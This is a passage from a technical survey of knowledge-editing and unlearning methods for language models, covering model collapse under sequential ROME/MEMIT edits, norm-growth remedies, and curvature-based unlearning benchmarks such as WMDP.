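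The comparison with AlphaEdit doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of projection. CrispEdit trained layers 19 to 23 by gradient descent, whereas AlphaEdit normally edits layers 4 to 8 of this model with a closed-form solution. Ikram and colleagues also chose CrispEdit's threshold separately for each dataset but used existing settings for the other methods. With $\gamma = 0.9$ instead of 0.7, CrispEdit's edit success was 71.2% with the instruction and 48.0% without, almost the same as AlphaEdit's. Its MMLU and GSM8K scores were still 69.4 and 73.0, so its better preservation of other abilities didn't depend on the choice of threshold.

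According to Ikram and colleagues, AlphaEdit did more damage despite its stricter constraint because a strict projection leaves too little room for the edits. To make the edits succeed, AlphaEdit has to treat so many directions as unused that its protection becomes weak.

CrispEdit didn't do best in every test. On WikiBigEdit, a set of recent changes to facts, its edit success without the instruction was 28.4%, compared with 73.9% for AlphaEdit, though the model's GSM8K score fell to 58.0 after AlphaEdit and was 74.0 after CrispEdit. CrispEdit also did more damage to a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, its MMLU score fell from 61.9 to 57.8 and its IFEval score from 48.3 to 32.8, although its GSM8K score hardly changed.

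### How much depends on the reference data

CrispEdit protects only what its reference dataset represents. For the Llama tests, Ikram and colleagues used Wikipedia passages and varied how many they included, keeping $\gamma$ at 0.9. The next table shows the results after the same 3,000 ZsRE edits, where edit success was measured with the instruction. The row for zero passages is plain fine-tuning.

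| Reference passages | Edit success | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.8 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 69.1 | 57.5 | 48.8 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 69.4 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| 10,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 68.4 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 68.3 |

Ten passages were too few, but 50 were enough to preserve nearly all of the measured abilities. Fifty may be enough partly because every token in a passage supplies its own input and gradient. Wikipedia text also protected arithmetic and instruction following, though it doesn't much resemble either, presumably because these abilities share many important weight directions with ordinary reading.

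The threshold $\gamma$ can matter even with plenty of reference data. With 10,000 passages, lowering it to 0.5 did little harm in the ZsRE test, but in the CounterFact test it reduced the GSM8K score from 73.5 to 43.5 and the IFEval score from 69.3 to 50.4. A threshold of 0.99 kept both scores near their original values on both datasets, but edit success on ZsRE fell to 37.8%.

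## How weight edits lead to collapse

Until 2024, a bug in ROME's code meant that a single edit could ruin a model. A long series of edits can still ruin one, because the damage builds up.

### Collapse after one edit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to edit GPT-J once for each fact in CounterFact, starting from the original model every time. Benchmarking thousands of edited models would have taken too long, so they measured each model's perplexity on 50 sentences and found that a few edits raised it enormously. The 30 models with the highest perplexity all did much worse than the original on two multiple-choice tests and on predicting the last word of a passage. One edit, meant to add the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, left GPT-J scoring near chance on all three tests and unable to write coherent text.

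In a second paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to ROME's code. ROME's formula divides by $k^\top C_0^{-1}k$, where $k$ is the key for the new fact and $C_0$ is the old-key covariance. To make edits work in different contexts, ROME averages the key over several prompts with random text in front of the subject. But the code used this average, $\bar k$, in some places and the key without any added text, $k^u$, in others. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the same mismatch independently and give the formula that the code actually computed for a new value $v$:

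$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v - Wk^u)\,(C_0^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{\bar k^\top C_0^{-1} k^u}$$

The denominator is always positive when the same key is on both sides of $C_0^{-1}$, but it can come close to zero when the two keys differ. Suppose $C_0$ is the identity matrix, $\bar k = (1, 0)$ and $k^u = (0.01, 1)$. The denominator is then 0.01 instead of the 1 that using $\bar k$ twice would give, so the patch is roughly 100 times too large. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 12.78 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for the edits that ruined the model, while the numerators differed by less than a factor of two.

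The two keys are usually similar, which is why most edits did no harm. In nearly all the harmful cases in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token can't attend to anything before it, and its key is very different from the keys of later tokens. Random text in front moves the subject to a later position, so $\bar k$ and $k^u$ no longer match. Llama-2-7B was mostly unaffected because its tokenizer puts a special token at the start of every text. All 21 CounterFact edits that ruined it had subjects ending in a full stop. Llama-2-7B has massive activations at the first token and the first full stop, which may explain the unusual keys in both cases, though Yang and colleagues did not investigate this.

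The correction is to use $\bar k$ throughout. The next table shows the highest perplexity that any of the harmful edits produced.

| Model | Before editing | After original ROME | After corrected ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

The corrected edits were harmless but often didn't work. On these difficult cases, GPT-J gave the new answer only 31% of the time, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced $k^u$. Adding random text to the test prompts raised this to 100%, but success on reworded prompts was only 33%.

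Sudden collapse from a single ROME edit is therefore mostly a problem of the past. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J using Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli's corrected code, the model preferred the new answer in 98% of cases, compared with 62% using the original code. But the patches still grew as the edits went on, and the model's other abilities declined.

### How repeated edits enlarge the weights

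Other methods also fail when edits accumulate. Yang and colleagues took the edits that had ruined models and applied them one after another. In nearly every combination of four editing methods and three models, the model collapsed within a few dozen edits.

One sign of trouble is that the norm of the edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) keeps growing. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The norms grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit, and they never fell after an edit. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports the same steady growth when ordinary fine-tuning changes only part of a model.

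Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain the growth as a feedback loop. Their analysis starts with an editor that changes the layer's output for a new key $k$ from $v_{\text{old}} = Wk$ to $v_{\text{new}}$, and doesn't change the output for any input at right angles to $k$. The squared norm then changes by a simple rule:

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

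The matrix splits into two orthogonal parts, so by Pythagoras's theorem its squared norm is the sum of theirs. The first part acts only on the direction of $k$ and has squared norm $\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2/\|k\|^2$. The second maps $k$ to zero. The edit replaces the first part and keeps the second, so the matrix's norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one.

Editors such as MEMIT compute the new value by adding a correction to the old one. Larger weights make the old value longer, which makes the new one longer too, and writing it into the matrix makes the weights larger still. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that the average squared lengths of both values rose roughly linearly with the squared norm of the weights, with a steeper slope for the new values. Each edit therefore increases the norm by a roughly constant percentage, so the norm grows exponentially. Their measurements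 for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and GPT-J fit this pattern well.

Exponential growth can look harmless at first. If each edit increases the norm by 0.2%, the first 100 edits increase it by only 22%. After 1,000 edits, the norm is about 7.4 times its original size, and the last 100 edits have added about six times as much as the first 100.

The larger weights increase the edited layers' share of the residual stream. Gupta and colleagues measured the length of the vector that each attention and MLP component added to the stream in Llama-3-8B. Layer 8's MLP accounted for about 1% of the total length before editing, about 7% after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and nearly 40% after 10,000 MEMIT edits. After the MEMIT edits, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Later layers normalise the stream before processing it, so the contributions of all the other layers become relatively small.

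### Fixing the length of the injected value

Norm-Anchor Scaling, the remedy that Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose, fixes the length of each new value before the editor writes it into the matrix:

$$v_{\text{new}} \leftarrow \tau\,\frac{v_{\text{new}}}{\|v_{\text{new}}\|}$$

The constant $\tau$ is the typical length of the new values in trial edits on the original model. If the weights grow, the old values still get longer but the new ones don't, so each edit adds less to the squared norm and the norm levels off. Limiting the size of each patch doesn't have this effect, because many small patches can still keep lengthening the values.

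In tests on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact edits applied one at a time, MEMIT collapsed after 400 edits without the anchor and after 1,500 with it. AlphaEdit collapsed after 4,000 edits without the anchor but lasted through all 20,877 with it. The anchor hardly weakened individual edits. Across 1,000 separate edits to the original model, it left MEMIT's success rate unchanged and raised AlphaEdit's by one percentage point.

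### Remembering past edits

AlphaEdit's term for protecting earlier edits also works in MEMIT. If $k_1, \dots, k_{t-1}$ are the keys of the earlier edits, the patch for edit $t$ becomes

$$\Delta_t = r_t k_t^\top \Big(k_t k_t^\top + \sum_{s<t} k_s k_s^\top + \lambda K_0K_0^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

where $r_t$ is the required change in the layer's output and $K_0$ contains the old keys.

This term protects the model's general abilities as well as the earlier edits. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues prove that the term reduces the total change to the weights if no two patches point in opposing directions. New patches tend to point in directions that earlier ones have not used, so their sum grows more slowly. For example, the sum of 1,000 patches of equal length is 1,000 times as long as one patch if they all point the same way, but only about 32 times as long if they are all at right angles to each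 other.

Simply making each patch smaller doesn't work as well. Liu and colleagues doubled MEMIT's penalty, replaced the past keys with random ones, and tried RECT, which deletes the smallest entries of each patch. All three reduced the total weight change somewhat but made the edits less successful.

BetaEdit combines this memory of past edits with AlphaEdit's projection and MEMIT's penalty. It also recalculates the projection after every 1,000 edits so that it covers the facts added so far. After 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time with BetaEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer 73.2% of the time and scored 57.4 on MMLU. The model had collapsed by then under both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, even though they also used the memory of past edits. BetaEdit's advantage was much smaller on GPT-J, where its success rate was 86.0% and AlphaEdit's was 82.6%.

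This protection depends on the edits having different keys. The editing methods take the key from the subject's last token, and CounterFact and ZsRE rarely contain two edits about the same subject, so the keys usually differ. When Liu and colleagues instead took the key from the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is", the keys overlapped heavily. Even with a memory of past edits, success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was only 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000. Someone who needs to update many facts about one person could face the same problem.

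### Shielding the strongest directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, decide what to protect from the original weights alone, without any reference text. Any matrix can be written as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term takes the component of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The dominant directions are those with the largest singular values. Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest terms in the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B, which together accounted for up to 5% of the sum of all singular values. The model retained about 63% of its performance on a set of language-understanding tests.

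They then divided the input directions into ten groups, each accounting for a tenth of that sum, and added random changes of equal norm to one group at a time. Changes to the most dominant groups caused sharp losses, while changes to the three weakest groups had little effect. The random changes affected all output directions equally, so the results probably differed because typical inputs have larger components along the dominant input directions. MEMIT's old-key covariance similarly measures how large typical inputs are along each direction.

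Their method, REVIVE, filters each patch that another editor produces:

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i>m}\sum_{j>m} (u_i^\top \Delta\, v_j)\; u_i v_j^\top$$

The first $m$ directions are the dominant ones. The filter removes every part of the patch that reads from a dominant input direction or writes to a dominant output direction.

When Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, adding REVIVE raised MEMIT's success rate from 62.3% to 95.6%. The models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their performance on the language-understanding tests, whereas the performance of models edited with plain MEMIT had fallen to almost zero after 3,000 edits. REVIVE also nearly stopped the norm from growing. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the norm from 105.5 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but only to 163.5 with it.

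### Making successive edits equal one batch

MEMIT can insert 10,000 facts in one batch without causing collapse, so the number of facts can't be the whole problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show how to edit one fact at a time and get the same matrix as a single batch would give. After $t$ edits, the batch solution is

$$W_t = W_0 + B_t A_t^{-1}, \qquad A_t = \lambda K_0K_0^\top + \sum_{i=1}^t k_i k_i^\top, \qquad B_t = \sum_{i=1}^t r_i k_i^\top$$

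where each $r_i$ is the required change relative to the original matrix $W_0$. A new fact adds one term to each sum, so the editor needs to store only $A_t$ and the current weights, not every past edit.

Ordinary sequential editing adds each patch to the previous ones without accounting for what those patches already do to the new key. The batch-equivalent update subtracts that effect and computes the keys and required changes from a saved copy of the original model. Like the norm anchor, using the saved copy should break the feedback loop, because growth in the edited weights can no longer lengthen the new values.

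Liu, Liu and colleagues derive upper bounds on the norm for three types of editor:

| Type of editor | Upper bound on the norm after $t$ edits |
|---|---|
| No memory of past edits | $\|W_0\| + \dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ |
| Remembers past edits | $\|W_0\| + \dfrac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}(1 + \log t)$ |
| Equivalent to one batch | $\|W_0\| + \dfrac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}$ |

The bounds assume that no key is longer than $C_k$ and no required change is longer than $C_r$. They also assume that the keys vary in every direction, so that the eigenvalues of their average $kk^\top$ are at least $\alpha$. The smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$ is $\lambda_{\min}$.

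The logarithm appears because the matrix that the editor inverts grows with each edit kept in memory. The patch for edit $t$ is therefore at most $C_rC_k/(\alpha t)$ in size. Adding these bounds gives a constant times $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1t$, which is at most $1 + \log t$. In the batch formula, $A_t$ and $B_t$ both grow in proportion to $t$, so the growth cancels. At 10,000 edits, the factors that depend on $t$ are 10,000 for an editor with no memory, about 10.2 for one with memory of past edits, and 1 for the batch-equivalent editor.

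The linear bound assumes that $C_r$ is constant. This assumption fails in the feedback loop, where the required changes get longer as the weights grow, so the bound is consistent with the exponential growth in *Norm Anchors*. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail near collapse. The constants can also be very large, because $\alpha$ is tiny if ordinary keys hardly vary in some directions. The bounds therefore explain the order of the methods better than they predict how many edits a model can take before it collapses.

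In the experiments, the methods did rank in that order. Editors without memory usually failed within a few hundred edits. MEMIT with memory lasted for thousands, but its norm rose steeply at around 6,000 edits, just as the model's abilities dropped sharply. The next table shows results for the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, with one CounterFact edit at a time.

| | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
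|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 98.8% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Gives it to reworded prompts | 54.4% | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| Keeps the old answer on unrelated facts | 11.3% | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Norm of the layer 4 matrix | 170 | 193 | 212 |

The norm was still rising at the end, but more slowly. The equivalence is exact only when the editor changes one layer, or several layers with independent targets. Standard MEMIT doesn't meet this condition, so the result can differ from that of a true batch. Rounding errors can also build up over thousands of updates.

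Methods that prevent collapse still allow some lesser damage. On CounterFact prompts about similar subjects, the unedited Llama-3-8B preferred the correct answer about 90% of the time. This fell to 60% after the full series of edits with norm anchoring, and to 62% after 10,000 MEMIT edits with REVIVE. Since the test compares two answers, guessing would score about 50%.

Some editors outside this family have made much longer series of edits without causing collapse. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that StableEdit, which rescales its edits using running statistics, was still stable after around 400,000 edits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

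### Whether norm growth causes the damage

Norm growth and collapse usually occur together, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. Gupta and colleagues came closest to testing the norm alone when they modified MEMIT to penalize the size of the weight change. They also tried stopping the search for each new value as soon as the new answer became the most likely one. Without this early stop, Llama-3-8B gave MEMIT's new facts an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for facts it had learned in training. The table shows the results after 10,000 edits to that model. Lower text variety means more repetition.

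| Method | Prefers the new answer | Correct on similar subjects | Text variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 51.3% | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8% | 50.3% | 561 |
| With the norm penalty | 85.7% | 58.5% | 367 |
| With both | 88.8% | 60.1% | 524 |

The norm penalty made the edits far more successful and preserved performance on other tasks for longer, which suggests that norm growth contributes to the damage. But the penalty did not reduce repetition, whereas early stopping did. It also helped much less with AlphaEdit and with EMMET, a batch version of ROME. The penalty changes the direction of each patch as well as the norm.

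Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, keep the norm exactly constant. They multiply the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding a patch. The multiplication rotates or reflects the layer's outputs without changing their lengths, and it preserves the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) had found that this ratio rises rapidly with every editing method it tested, and had linked the rise to the loss of old knowledge. After 4,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, 98.9% of edits succeeded with the orthogonal method and 90.2% with AlphaEdit. But the orthogonal method also chooses which layers to edit for each fact, which improved its results in a separate test, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the constant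 norm.

Keeping the norm constant doesn't guarantee that an edit is safe. Randomly rotating a layer's outputs preserves both the norm and the condition number of its weight matrix, but later layers would receive vectors that no longer represent what they did in training.

Other results suggest that the norm is only part of the explanation. MEMIT still collapsed after 1,500 edits even when anchoring had stopped the norm's explosive growth. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changes of equal norm did very different amounts of damage depending on their direction. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges* reports that activations after the edited layers got shorter even as the weights grew, and that they moved to a different region of the activation space.

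Most likely, both size and direction matter. Repeated edits disturb directions that the model relies on, and the feedback loop makes each new disturbance larger. REVIVE's success fits this account but doesn't prove it, because removing the dominant part of a patch also makes the patch smaller. Two direct tests would help separate the effects. One would multiply a layer's original matrix by 2 or 10, which changes its norm but none of its directions. The other would shrink the edited matrix of a collapsed model back to its original norm and check whether any lost abilities return.

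## Keeping unlearning close to the original model

For a weight patch, the editor computes a target value for the layer's output. An unlearning update usually has no such target, because nobody knows exactly how the model would behave if it had never seen the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$. Training instead minimises a forget loss, which makes the model worse on $\mathcal{D}_f$, plus $\lambda$ times a retain loss, which limits the change on the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$. Training settles where the two terms balance, which may not happen.

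### Three retain terms

The usual retain terms are the ordinary training loss on retained answers, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, and the squared distance from its activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

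$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\big]$$

The averages are over the retain set, $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, and $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer.

The ordinary loss doesn't depend on the original model. If the model gives a retained answer a probability of 90%, raising it to 99% lowers the loss, so this term changes the model even when there is nothing to forget. The other two terms and their gradients are zero at $\theta_0$, so they have no effect on the first training step, but their effect grows as the model drifts. Some methods combine the terms. For example, one objective in *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) adds both the ordinary loss and a KL term to its forget loss.

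The KL term protects much better against losing an answer altogether when the original model comes first, as in *Unlearning What Matters* (2026). Suppose the original model gives two good answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the edited model gives them 0.999 and 0.001. With the original model first, the divergence is 2.76 nats, and it grows without limit as the second answer's probability approaches zero. With the edited model first, it is 0.69 nats and can hardly grow any further.

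The activation term comes from Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method from 2024. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes RMU as pushing the activations at one layer toward a random direction on forget-set text, while keeping them near their original values on retained text. RMU trains only the MLP weights of that layer and the two before it. If the activations at that layer stayed the same at every token, the later layers would receive the same input and the predictions wouldn't change. But the squared distance from the original activations, like other plain limits on length, ignores how sensitive the output is to each direction.

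### Why gradient ascent tends to collapse

The simplest forget loss reverses ordinary training by minimising the log-probability of the forget-set answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Unlearning by gradient ascent minimizes a loss that has no lower bound. Halving an answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the loss by 0.69, and so does halving it from 0.0008 to 0.0004. Further forgetting can therefore lower the loss enough to outweigh any finite damage to the model's performance on retained text.

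The gradient also grows as the model forgets an answer. The derivative of $\ln p$ with respect to the token's own score is $1 - p$, which is 0.1 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 when it gives the token 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on answers the model has already forgotten, whereas ordinary training slows down as the model learns an answer. In tests, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that gradient ascent ruined the model's general usefulness within tens of steps.

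Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), also from 2024, uses a loss that can't fall below zero. With $r = p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$ as the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one, the formula that *CALIBURN* gives is equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\ln(1 + r^\beta)\big]$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

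$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

At the start $r = 1$, so $w = 1$ and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundredth as likely. How much NPO slows the collapse therefore depends on $\beta$, and developers still usually add a retain term.

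Other methods, such as CALIBURN, make a similar adjustment for each token. CALIBURN weights each token according to the model's current confidence, and with $\beta = 1$ the weight is the token's current probability. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) keeps the gradient-ascent loss but passes the trained weight changes through a bounded function, so the model's weights can't grow without limit.

### Trust regions for unlearning

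A bounded loss controls how hard training pushes but not which weights absorb the push. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, choose the direction that achieves the most forgetting for a given KL divergence on the retain set. For a small weight change $\delta$, the gain in forgetting is about $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is a gradient computed on the forget set. The KL divergence is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$, where $G$ is the curvature matrix for the retain set. The problem is then

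$$\max_\delta \; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^\top G\,\delta \le \varepsilon^2$$

The solution has the same form as FishBack's, except that the limit on KL divergence sets its length:

$$\delta^\star = \varepsilon\,\frac{G^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1} g}}$$

Every step therefore moves the model by about $\varepsilon^2/2$ nats on retained text, whatever $g$ is. The resulting method, K-FADE, approximates $G$ much as CrispEdit does. But CrispEdit removes the most sensitive directions completely, while K-FADE shrinks each direction in proportion to its sensitivity.

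An ordinary KL penalty uses a small batch of retained text to estimate the damage at each step, whereas $G$ summarises the whole retain set. McKinney and colleagues found that $G$ should leave out the forget set. Including it generally made the updates less specific, presumably because it protected some of the predictions that unlearning had to change.

The test of K-FADE used Zephyr-7B and WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone misuse biology or carry out cyberattacks. Guessing would score 25% on WMDP. K-FADE took eight steps and recomputed $G$ before each one. The table compares it with RMU and ELM, a method that uses KL and fluency penalties. The last column gives the KL divergence per token on answers to 30,000 general instructions that K-FADE had not used to compute $G$.

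| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

ELM, RMU and K-FADE removed the targeted knowledge about equally well and left the model with similar MMLU scores, but K-FADE changed its answers to ordinary instructions much less on average. The methods also did different kinds of damage that the averages don't show. ELM changed nearly every answer somewhat and made the model noticeably worse at programming. RMU and K-FADE kept most answers closer to the original but changed a few drastically, and both made the model produce gibberish on some texts that mentioned topics such as viruses or hacking.

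Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, reverse the roles of the two aims. They minimise the KL divergence from the original model, subject to a limit for every fact $u$ that the model must forget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_u(\theta) \le b_u$$

The score $S_u$ is the answer's average log-probability per token after the relevant question, minus the same average after a similar question with no connection to the answer. The limit $b_u$ is $\ln 2$ below the original score, so the model must roughly halve the advantage that the relevant question gives each answer token. Once it has done so for every fact, further forgetting brings no gain.

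The PTP-U method begins with curvature-based steps and tests each on the actual model. If the real effect differs too much from the predicted one, it rejects the step and tries a smaller one, as a classical trust-region algorithm would. The next stage trains the model back toward its original predictions on unrelated text and reverses any update that breaks a forgetting limit or fails to reduce the KL divergence.

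The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show what this recovery stage adds. The WMDP column is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

| Version | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0% | 68.4% |
| Curvature-based steps only | 29.2% | 57.9% |
| With recovery | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| With recovery but no forgetting limits | 44.6% | 64.8% |

Recovery restored more than half of the lost MMLU score without raising the WMDP score, so much of the damage was unnecessary for that level of forgetting. Chen and colleagues call such changes recoverable drift. Removing the forgetting limits during recovery raised the MMLU score by only one more point and restored about half of the WMDP score lost in unlearning.

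Some of these papers use the term "trust region" more loosely than others. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) derive a similar step for restoring refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. They start with a limit based on the curvature of the retain loss but drop it to save computation, and control the step size separately. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps the classical rule for rejecting steps and shrinking the region. It also bounds the distance between the unlearned model and the best model for the retained data alone.

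### Damage falls on the neighbours

Linear regression shows why damage concentrates near the forgotten data. The model predicts $x^\top\theta$ for an input $x$. Let $e_f = x_f^\top\theta - y_f$ be its error on a forgotten example $(x_f, y_f)$. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, adds $2\eta e_f x_f$ to the weights. The prediction for another input $x_q$ therefore changes by

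$$2\eta e_f\, x_q^\top x_f$$

The shift is proportional to the inner product of the two inputs. If $2\eta e_f = 0.5$ and all inputs have length 1, the shift is 0.45 for an input whose cosine with the forgotten one is 0.9, and 0.05 for one whose cosine is 0.1.

Repeating the step does much more damage because the error $e_f$ grows each time. With $2\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the error by 1.1, so after 50 steps it is about 117 times its original size. By then, even the output for the input with cosine 0.1 has shifted by nearly 12 times the original error. Outputs for nearby inputs degrade first, but enough steps will damage the output for every input that isn't at right angles to the forgotten example.

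Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compare unlearned models with models retrained without the forget set. This separates collateral damage from changes that retraining would also cause. For gradient ascent in linear regression, they prove that the extra squared error on a retained example is proportional to $(x_q^\top x_f)^2$, apart from a term that shrinks as the training set grows. In the example, the damage is therefore 81 times as large for the input with cosine 0.9 as for the one with cosine 0.1. They find a similar pattern for random labelling, which trains the model on random answers for the forget set. With this method, the damage depends on how much of an input lies in the span of the forgotten examples.

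They then tested image classifiers. In one experiment they deleted half of the couch images from the training data of a network that recognises 100 kinds of object. Influence Unlearning, one of the methods in the next table, estimates how the deleted images affected the weights and subtracts that effect. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches | Forgotten couches |
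|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 68.6 |
| Influence Unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 70.6 |
| Random labelling | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 73.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 53.4 |

After Influence Unlearning, the model misclassifies a quarter of the retained couch images, although the method looks almost perfect when measured on all retained images. Gradient ascent hurt performance on the retained couch images slightly more than on the forgotten ones, so it made the model worse at classifying couches in general instead of making it forget only the chosen images.

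Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to unsuitable targets. A retrained model would still recognise about half of the forgotten couches because it learned from the other couches. Pushing the predictions toward random labels therefore changes them too much. Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small network on the retained images nearest to the forget set and uses its predictions as the targets. Choosing those images at random instead lowered accuracy on the forgotten couches to 20.0%, far below the retrained model's 47.4%. The method came closest to retraining overall, although random labelling did better on new couches.

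### Evidence from language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026, *What Should LLMs Forget*) found the same pattern in a language model. After they made the model forget facts about real people, its answers to retained questions changed more when the questions' representations were closer to those of the forget set.

Proximity alone doesn't show that shared representations cause the damage, since similar questions also tend to share words and topics. Wybitul and colleagues tested this more directly by training six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. For a share of training that varied between models, biology articles could update only a small reserved part of the network. The larger this share, the more the model's representations of biology differed from those of other subjects. The researchers then used the same data and methods to make each model forget biology.

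With both RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the loss on retained text rose about a quarter as much in the models with the best-separated representations as in the ordinary model, for the same amount of forgetting. With another method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the rise was smaller by a factor of only 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. Loss rose more on articles about medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and were not in the retain set, than on the retained articles. The experiment held the data and algorithms constant, but the special training may also have changed other properties of the models.

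Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, give a mathematical reason to expect damage nearby. If an update moves the representation $z_i$ of a forgotten question, the representation $z_j$ of another question must move by at least

$$\|\Delta z_i\| - L\,\|z_i - z_j\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the update's effect can vary between inputs. For example, if $\|\Delta z_i\| = 1$ and $L\|\Delta\theta\| = 2$, a question at distance 0.1 must move by at least 0.8. At a distance of 0.5 or more, the formula guarantees no movement. The result applies to any training, and it doesn't show that the movement changes an answer. But it does mean that an update can't avoid disturbing the closest representations without varying very sharply between them.

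### Why a random retain set misses them

A retain set drawn at random from general text contains few neighbours. If 1% of the examples are neighbours, about 72% of random batches of 32 contain none. Even when a batch contains one, it has little effect on the average loss. If the loss on every neighbour rises by 1 nat and nothing else changes, the average retain loss rises by 0.01 nats. A curvature matrix averaged over the same data gives neighbours similarly little protection.

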